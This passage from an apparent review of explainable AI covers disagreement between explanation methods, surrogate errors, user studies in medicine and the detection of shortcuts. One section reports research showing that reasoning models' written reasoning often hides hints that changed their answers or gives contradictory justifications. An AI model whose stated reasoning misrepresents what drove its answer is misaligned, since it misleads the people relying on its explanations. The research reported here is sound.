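Explanation methods can disagree even when a model is simple and every explanation is correct. For example, the lender's formula from earlier is 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2. One applicant has an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000, while the average applicant has an income of £40,000 and debts of £8,000.

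| Method | Income | Debt | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | −0.2 | Effect of another £1,000 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | −2 | Contribution compared with an amount of zero |
| SHAP | −1 | −0.4 | Contribution compared with the average applicant |

Debt is the most important feature in the first row, and income is the most important in the other two. Income counts in the applicant's favour under one method and against her under another. All six numbers are correct because each row measures something different.

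*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods for explaining black boxes, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple function to the model near one case. They differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. This is consistent with Krishna and colleagues' results, in which methods that report slopes agreed with each other, as did methods that multiply slopes by the distance from a baseline, but the two groups disagreed.

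Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. Disagreement becomes dangerous when users don't know what each method measures, and many apparently don't. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

### Explanations that change

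An explanation can also change when a developer retrains the model. With the earlier table, which lists weight in both kilograms and pounds, one training run may produce a model that relies on kilograms and the next an equally accurate model that relies on pounds. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A faithful ranking has to put kilograms first for one model and pounds first for the other, so a ranking that never changes is wrong about one of them. The only other choice is an incomplete ranking that leaves the two features unranked, which is probably the most honest answer to a manager who asks what drives the predictions.

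The proof assumes only that some good models rank the features differently from others, and it applies to any type of model. Retraining a readable model could therefore change its ranking too, but people could at least see that the formula had changed.

Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical cases. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that this happens because these explanations approximate a complex function with a simpler one. He also argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. He relies on earlier research and doesn't measure the problem himself.

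An explanation that changes suddenly can still be faithful to the model. If a decision tree applies one set of rules to patients under 65 and another to everyone else, the explanation should change on a patient's 65th birthday. An explanation that changed smoothly would be wrong on at least one side of that birthday. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof that attribution methods whose output always varies smoothly can lead to bad advice near a model's decision boundary, where the best way to change the result may switch abruptly. Stability is useful evidence of faithfulness only if someone also checks that the model itself behaves smoothly in that region.

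### How a straight line can turn age into race

ProPublica used a linear surrogate model when it claimed that COMPAS scores depended on race, and Rudin objects that COMPAS itself seems to be nonlinear. An invented example, with a straight line for age, shows how such a mismatch can create an effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age: 9 points at age 20, and 3 points at 40 and at 60. Of four black defendants, three are 20 and one is 60. Of four white defendants, one is 20, two are 40 and one is 60. The best-fitting linear model with age and race is

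score = 10.5 − 0.15 × age + 1.5 if the defendant is black

The real formula doesn't use race. The surrogate's straight line is too low at age 20 and too high at age 40, and because a larger share of the black defendants are 20, the surrogate uses race to correct part of the error. A journalist who read the 1.5 points as a penalty for being black would be wrong about the formula. Black defendants do get higher scores on average (7.5 compared with 4.5), but whether that is fair is a separate question.

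The example shows only that such a mistake is possible. Outsiders can't be sure whether ProPublica made that mistake while the COMPAS formula is secret. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica would then have been offering a reasonable summary of who got high scores, without claiming to show how COMPAS calculated them.

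All the errors described so far can happen when everyone is honest. Companies can also give misleading or manipulated explanations, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that outsiders have only a limited ability to check for this.

### When an approximation is good enough

Defenders of these tools reply that an approximation can be wrong about many things and still answer the user's question. LIME revealed that the text classifier relied on message headers without describing the whole classifier. A developer whose model has 20 features might use SHAP to choose three to investigate, then change each one and rerun the model. In the twin-model example, SHAP correctly shows that the debt and the missed payment both matter, and one more run shows what happens without the debt. Unlike the developer, the rejected applicant usually can't run the model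 and has only the SHAP values.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. That would save users some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be wrong. Agreement would be more reassuring if it arose because the model had become simpler around each case, which a developer could test by running the model on slightly changed versions of the case.

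Defenders also argue that benchmarks can identify the better methods. But nobody knows the correct explanation of a real black box, so each benchmark needs a substitute for it. One substitute is the drop in accuracy after removing the features an explanation marks as important and retraining the model. This test can reject a true explanation. If the data include weight in both kilograms and pounds, and the original model used only kilograms, the retrained model will use pounds instead and predict just as well.

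DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a test that doesn't require retraining the model. The test counts how many cases with the same or very similar explanations got the same prediction. If 95 of 100 applicants with the explanation "high debt" were refused, the explanation predicts the outcome well. But the model might be refusing them for something correlated with high debt, as race is correlated with age in the COMPAS data.

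Tests with a known answer are more convincing. Researchers can build a task in which only one object determines the label, as in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, or run the model repeatedly to find out whether a feature matters, as Bilodeau and colleagues did. These tests separate good methods from bad ones for a given question. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that a method that did well on one of their tables could be no better than guessing on another, and they saw no way to predict this without strong additional knowledge. A hospital would therefore have to test the method on its own model, and in running that test it may answer its question directly, without the method.

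### The reasons that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in fluent sentences, which people may believe more readily than a bar chart. Leonelli warns that fluent text is not evidence of sound reasoning, and that a public agency can't simply replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes making the decision with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract values such as income and residency from the documents, and the network would calculate eligibility from them. People could check that calculation, but he concedes that the step from text to variables is unsolved.

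If the language model makes the decision itself, researchers can test its written reasons by changing the question and checking whether the reasons reflect the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes added a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

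In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, in a separate question, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, with plausible reasons each time. By the researchers' criteria, this happened for 13% of the question pairs with GPT-4o mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

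Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on one test and badly on the other. Looking for contradictory answers exposes only reasons that can't both be right, while planting hints also exposes reasons that are sensible but incomplete. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the percentages may no longer hold, but an agency could repeat the hint test on its own system. For example, it could change an applicant's nationality in a copy of the file and, if the decision changed, check whether the stated reasons mentioned nationality.

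## Do explanations help people decide?

An explanation can match what a model computes without reducing people's mistakes. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to some people and not to others. They then compare how much people say they trust the model (usually on a scale from 1 to 5), how often their final decisions match its advice, and how often those decisions are correct. Correct decisions matter most to the patient or the loan applicant, and neither trust in the model nor agreement with it guarantees them.

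For yes-or-no decisions, a simple formula connects agreement with correctness:

share of correct decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases (q), and doctors follow it in 90% of the cases it gets right (a) and 60% of those it gets wrong (b, which measures overreliance). They then decide correctly in 82.5% of cases. If an explanation makes them four percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad, that figure rises to 85.3%. The doctors are no better at telling good advice from bad, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people understood the model.

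### A price model that people could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people use its predictions well. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers built both versions to give the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

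The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people with the eight-feature black box were in theirs. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though their estimates for ordinary apartments would have been better if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

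The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to a tenth, which brought them closer to those in the rest of the country, and got the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model did best.

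This result is a problem for Rudin's argument that a judge who can see how a score adds up can correct for what it leaves out. Everyone in the experiment could see the number of bedrooms, and people with a readable model could also see how much the model added for a bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In line with this, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. But the participants were amateurs paid a flat $2.50, and a judge who used the same short score every week might learn to notice when it doesn't fit a case.

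### A model no better than its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations had helped, the models were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, about the same as guessing. With the model's help they were right 75% of the time, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that made people follow the model more often would have improved their results.

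Bansal, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore picked cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some people saw its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words selected using LIME. For the test questions, the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

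On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. Adding highlights gave 88%, which is not a meaningful difference. Explanations also made no significant difference on the book reviews or the test questions.

On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model got 84% of the reviews right, so a one-point gain on those would offset a loss of about five points on the rest. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the loss on the model's mistakes must have been several times larger than the gain on its correct answers.

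The book reviews were an exception. Highlights improved accuracy on them by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on books were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the model less after seeing a few obvious ones.

### Clinicians with sound and biased advice

Doctors could be harder to mislead than people judging beer reviews. In a randomized trial from April 2022 to January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

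The clinicians assessed two patients without a model and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

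| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's results are consistent with a recovery of as much as seven points, but even that would leave clinicians doing worse than with no model.

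Based on these figures, if every prediction came from one of these two models, clinicians without explanations would become less accurate overall once more than about 20% of predictions were biased. With explanations, the limit would be about 33%. The difference between the two limits is as uncertain as the figures behind it. But in both groups, a biased prediction reduced accuracy much more than a sound one improved it, so a hospital gains more by finding the bias before clinicians see the predictions.

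### Specialists reading images

A study of skin cancer diagnosis had a more favourable result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. The dermatologists first saw the photographs with only an AI system's predicted diagnosis, and later saw them with a diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features that pointed to melanoma or a mole and marked where they were. The researchers had trained the system on explanations written by dermatologists, so its explanations used terms the participants already knew.

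Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of moles correctly cleared, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This gain is statistically significant but small, roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because everyone saw the explanations second, part of the gain may come from looking at the same photographs again. Greater agreement could also explain some of it, since the four-point rise in agreement in the earlier example produced the same gain of 2.8 points.

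In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of order by randomly splitting 31 medical geneticists into two groups. The geneticists looked at 18 photographs of children's faces and decided which of five genetic syndromes each child had, if any. They answered first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction. One group also saw heat maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. For each syndrome, the researchers had chosen two photographs that the model classified correctly and one that it got wrong.

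Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in the group that saw only predictions and by 3.1 points in the group that also saw explanations, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few participants. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups. Explanations did seem to help the geneticists doubt wrong predictions, though they apparently still followed them. Confidence in those cases fell by 0.15 points on a five-step scale in the group with explanations and by 0.06 in the other group.

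### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured trust, agreement and accuracy in the same people. Nine sonographers and one doctor in training estimated the age of fetuses by eye from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a prediction and an explanation. The explanations came from a prototype network, which compares parts of the image with parts of training images.

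| Average | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Seeing the model's prediction made the clinicians much more accurate. Of the changes in the last column, only the small rise in their confidence in their own estimates was statistically significant. Their trust in the model and their reliance on it did not rise significantly. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions. It is surprising that they overruled the model as often as they did, because they don't normally judge age by eye.

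Agreement alone doesn't show whether a clinician was right to follow the model. Nicolson and colleagues counted a clinician's response as appropriate if she relied on the model when its estimate was better than hers, or didn't rely on it when its estimate was worse. Clinicians responded appropriately 65.8% of the time with predictions alone and 69.2% of the time with explanations, which again was not a significant difference.

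Clinicians' reactions to the explanations varied widely. One went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98% after seeing explanations, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time, with or without explanations. Clinicians who said the explanations helped tended to improve, and those who found them unhelpful tended to get worse. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. A hospital might therefore let staff try the explanations and then choose whether to keep them, although a pattern among ten people is weak evidence for such a policy.

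### Radiologists and written reasoning

Language models can explain their advice in sentences that a doctor can compare with the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to write a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases. One randomly chosen group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms. The table shows the gains over the group that worked alone, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

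| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

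Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, beating the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points without making radiologists more likely to accept a wrong answer. The list of five possible diagnoses did much worse, although doctors are trained to consider several. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis four times out of five when it was at the top of the list with a wrong reason beside it. The list may have made it look as if someone had already considered the alternatives.

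GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning, so radiologists who saw that reasoning had better answers to follow. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether each answer and explanation was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right with every form of advice or wrong with every form, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where the advice could make the most difference. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reading the reasons.

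It also doesn't show that the reasons were faithful. As the hint experiments showed, a language model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. A radiologist can still use a sentence such as "the mass contains fat" without knowing whether it affected the model's answer, because she can check the scan to see whether it is true.

### Counting the results

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In the ten studies that measured attitudes such as trust, explanations increased them in four, reduced them in three and made no difference in three.

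Some of the drops in trust were appropriate, because the explanation accompanied wrong advice. But in three studies, explanations made professionals more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Expertise may offer some protection, since experts in two other studies were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Explanations of the individual case worked better than general information about the model. This suits the doctor from the sepsis example better than the safety assessor.

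A count like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and a study that found no effect may have had too few participants to detect one. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. Only two took place in real clinical work, and 12 used advice the researchers had made up. A doctor filling in a survey has no patient waiting and no colleague to ask, so she may read explanations she would skip on a busy ward.

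*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 74 studies of many kinds of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination did better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not change this. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test. A doctor may improve a great deal with a model's help and still fail it, as the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age did.

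### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out when an explanation could help. They start with the value of any piece of information V to a perfect reasoner:

value of V = E[ max over a of E(u(a, s) | V) ] − max over a of E(u(a, s))

Here a is an action, such as ordering a biopsy; s is the true state, such as whether the patient has the disease; and u measures how good the action is in that state. E is the average over possible cases. The first part of the formula is the average result of choosing the best action in each case after seeing V. The second part is the average result of choosing the best single action for all cases without seeing V.

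They then prove that an explanation does not help a perfect reasoner who already has the features and the prediction. The explanation is calculated from those two things, so it can't contain any information about the patient that isn't already in them. However, the perfect reasoner also knows how often each combination of features goes with each disease, and no doctor knows that. An explanation can therefore help people only by drawing their attention to information they have but are not using.

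An explanation can't make decisions more accurate than the available information allows. Suppose perfect use of a hospital's records would let a doctor correctly judge whether a patient has pneumonia 90% of the time. If she is already right 80% of the time with a model's prediction, adding an explanation can improve her accuracy by at most ten percentage points. It might help if it draws her attention to a blood test she overlooked, but not if it only points out a fever she has already taken into account.

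Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people used little of the available information on their own, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heat maps over the words improved accuracy by ten percentage points, and similar reviews improved it by eight. But heat maps that highlighted words at random improved it by seven. Random highlights carry no information about the review, so much of the benefit probably came from something other than the content of the explanations, such as people paying more attention or following a model that was far better than they were.

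In the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using. The measured effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues say that the same calculation would have predicted this before the experiment began. A hospital could do this calculation with few resources by recording how doctors decide without explanations and then checking whether the explanations would improve those decisions.

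### Whether people have to be able to check it

In 2024 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the advice. Guo and colleagues disagree. A warning that the model is unreliable for transplant patients doesn't let a doctor verify any single prediction, but it helps her decide when to rely on her own judgment. So an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people verify the advice, although a doctor who wants to know whether a particular prediction is wrong still needs something to compare with the patient.

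The type of explanation seems to matter. In their review of medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found that several studies linked explanations by example or by named concepts to better results and better opinions of the system. Feature attributions, such as heat maps, more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. A dermatologist can look for a named feature in a photograph, whereas a heat map only shows her where to look. Ud Din and colleagues call all of this evidence methodologically fragile, so it justifies testing explanations that use named concepts, but not yet preferring them.

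### Deciding first, warnings and feedback

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people decide before they see the advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 new people to price all 12 apartments before telling them that a model existed. They then measured how far people moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

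Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box about the same weight. But those who saw a readable model were better at correcting its mistakes than similar people in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had noticed the strange layouts while working alone. The researchers also changed other parts of the experiment, such as the number of practice apartments, so deciding first may not fully explain the improvement.

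Deciding before seeing a model's prediction may not be enough to protect people from its errors. The geneticists all wrote down a diagnosis first, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by about 21 points. Deciding first gives people an opinion to compare with the advice, but they still have to work out which is right.

A warning about unusual cases may work better. In the fourth apartment experiment, the harm from seeing the model's weights essentially disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out the odd layout. The note worked because the researchers knew which apartments were odd. A hospital would need a program that detects unusual patients, specifically those for whom the model fails.

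Bansal and colleagues tried using the model's confidence as the warning. When the model was sure, they highlighted only the words that supported its answer. When it was less sure, they also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. The extra highlights appeared on 25 of the 50 reviews in each set, including seven of the model's eight mistakes. People agreed with the model less often in those 25 cases, but they weren't more accurate overall, because someone who doubts the model still has to find the right answer herself.

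People might also learn when to trust a model if they saw how their decisions turned out. Only ten of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave participants feedback by showing them the right answers as they went along. Berger and colleagues compared these with the other studies. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination of person and AI performed 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they had explanations but no feedback, the combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

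Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is, but they say the evidence is only correlational. Only 24 of the results come from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Bansal and colleagues told people the right answer after every case, yet people did no better with explanations than with the model's confidence alone.

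Feedback is also hardest to give where it would be most useful. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Hospitals could let staff practise on past cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. Staff would then see the model's mistakes before they had to catch one while treating a patient, but only the kinds of mistake that someone had already found.

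## Do readable models and explanations reveal dangerous faults?

An accuracy test can miss a dangerous fault because the test cases usually come from the same records as the training cases. A shortcut that works on the training cases also works on the test cases and raises the model's score. Supporters of interpretability argue that a person who can see what the model relies on may spot such a fault before it hurts anyone.

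### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death, and doctors would admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that neural networks predicted best, with a ranking accuracy of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

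Another program in the project learned readable rules from the same kind of data. One rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

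The rule correctly described past patients, but a model that followed it would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive. No accuracy test on the project's records could have revealed this fault, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received that treatment. Data from another hospital probably wouldn't have revealed it either if doctors there also treated asthma urgently.

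The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They could leave asthmatic patients out of the training data, delete the asthma feature, or label every asthmatic patient as having died. But they could not find out what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received prompt care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

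### Editing the model

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its ranking accuracy was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). It also predicted a lower risk for asthmatic patients.

Suppose one patient's terms add up to −2, including −0.3 for asthma. The logistic formula converts −2 to a risk of 12%. If doctors delete the asthma term, the total rises to −1.7 and the risk to 15%. If they replace it with +0.3, the risk becomes 20%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

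The records don't show how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care, so doctors have to guess what new value to give the asthma term. Deleting the term may leave part of the pattern in place, because other features, such as wheezing, are correlated with asthma. Deleting the asthma feature from a neural network and retraining it could be worse, since the network might learn to use those other features instead.

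The additive model also revealed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, which Caruana and colleagues suspect has the same cause as the asthma pattern. The curve for heart rate had a strange flat stretch. The records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 and gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered their heart rate normal or hadn't measured it. If a hospital had entered real heart rates in that range, the model would have estimated their effect on risk without any data.

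Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, while a doctor deciding on treatment wants to know what would happen without that care.

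This case is better evidence for examining what models have learned than for using only readable models. The researchers learned about the likely fault in the neural networks from a less accurate model. A hospital could train a readable model beside its black box and treat anything odd in it as a sign of a possible fault in the black box. It could then change "asthma" from yes to no in a few hundred records and see how the black box's predictions change. But this would miss any dangerous pattern that only the black box had learned, and the project rejected the neural networks because of that risk.

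### Huskies and wolves

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations could expose a fault in an image classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at the classifier's predictions for ten photographs. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

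| Of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The improvement is large, but nearly half of the students had already thought of snow after seeing only the predictions. No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from having more time to think. The students also knew about shortcuts from their studies, and snow is easy to recognise and clearly separate from the animal.

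People without this training could still recognize a faulty classifier when the features were words. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the classifier that relied on message headers with a version trained on cleaned-up posts. The original was right more often on posts like its training data (94.0% against 88.6%), but less often on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Members of the public who saw explanations were good at picking the second classifier as the better one, even though it scored lower on the posts. In another experiment, people spent about 11 minutes deleting words that seemed irrelevant, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

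In both experiments, people did better when a program chose which posts they saw. The program picked posts whose explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible. The choice matters because an explanation of a single case can reveal a shortcut only if the case contains it. Rare shortcuts are easy to miss, just as rare failures are in testing. If 2% of X-rays carry a particular hospital's tag, a developer who looks at ten random explanations has an 18% chance of seeing one with the tag. She would need to look at about 150 for a 95% chance.

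### Faults that researchers planted

Famous examples are a biased sample because researchers rarely write papers about faults that an explanation failed to reveal. They can avoid this bias by planting a fault and checking whether people find it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy. Heat maps from many methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, correctly gave weight to the background.

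Heat maps that show a fault do not always lead people to reject the model. In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated each model from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it). For a model that relied on image backgrounds, most testers said that the heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, and some testers still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

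In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked what happens when the user does not know what the shortcut might be. In one test, networks estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands. The researchers had pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as faulty only if this changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time.

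When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps usually highlighted it. They also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. On X-rays without the tag, the heat maps gave no useful sign of the fault. They differed from those of a sound network (for plain gradients, the similarity was 0.37, where 1 means identical), but an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, but it also relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut.

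The researchers also tried a less visible shortcut, a slight blur in the background. None of the heat map methods detected it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, where 5 means "definitely".

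| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training cases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more hesitant about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Seeing influential training cases made them just as hesitant about the sound model. The only group that rejected the faulty model had been warned and could see how strongly the predictions depended on named concepts. That method requires someone to define each concept in advance, so it can only confirm faults that people already suspect.

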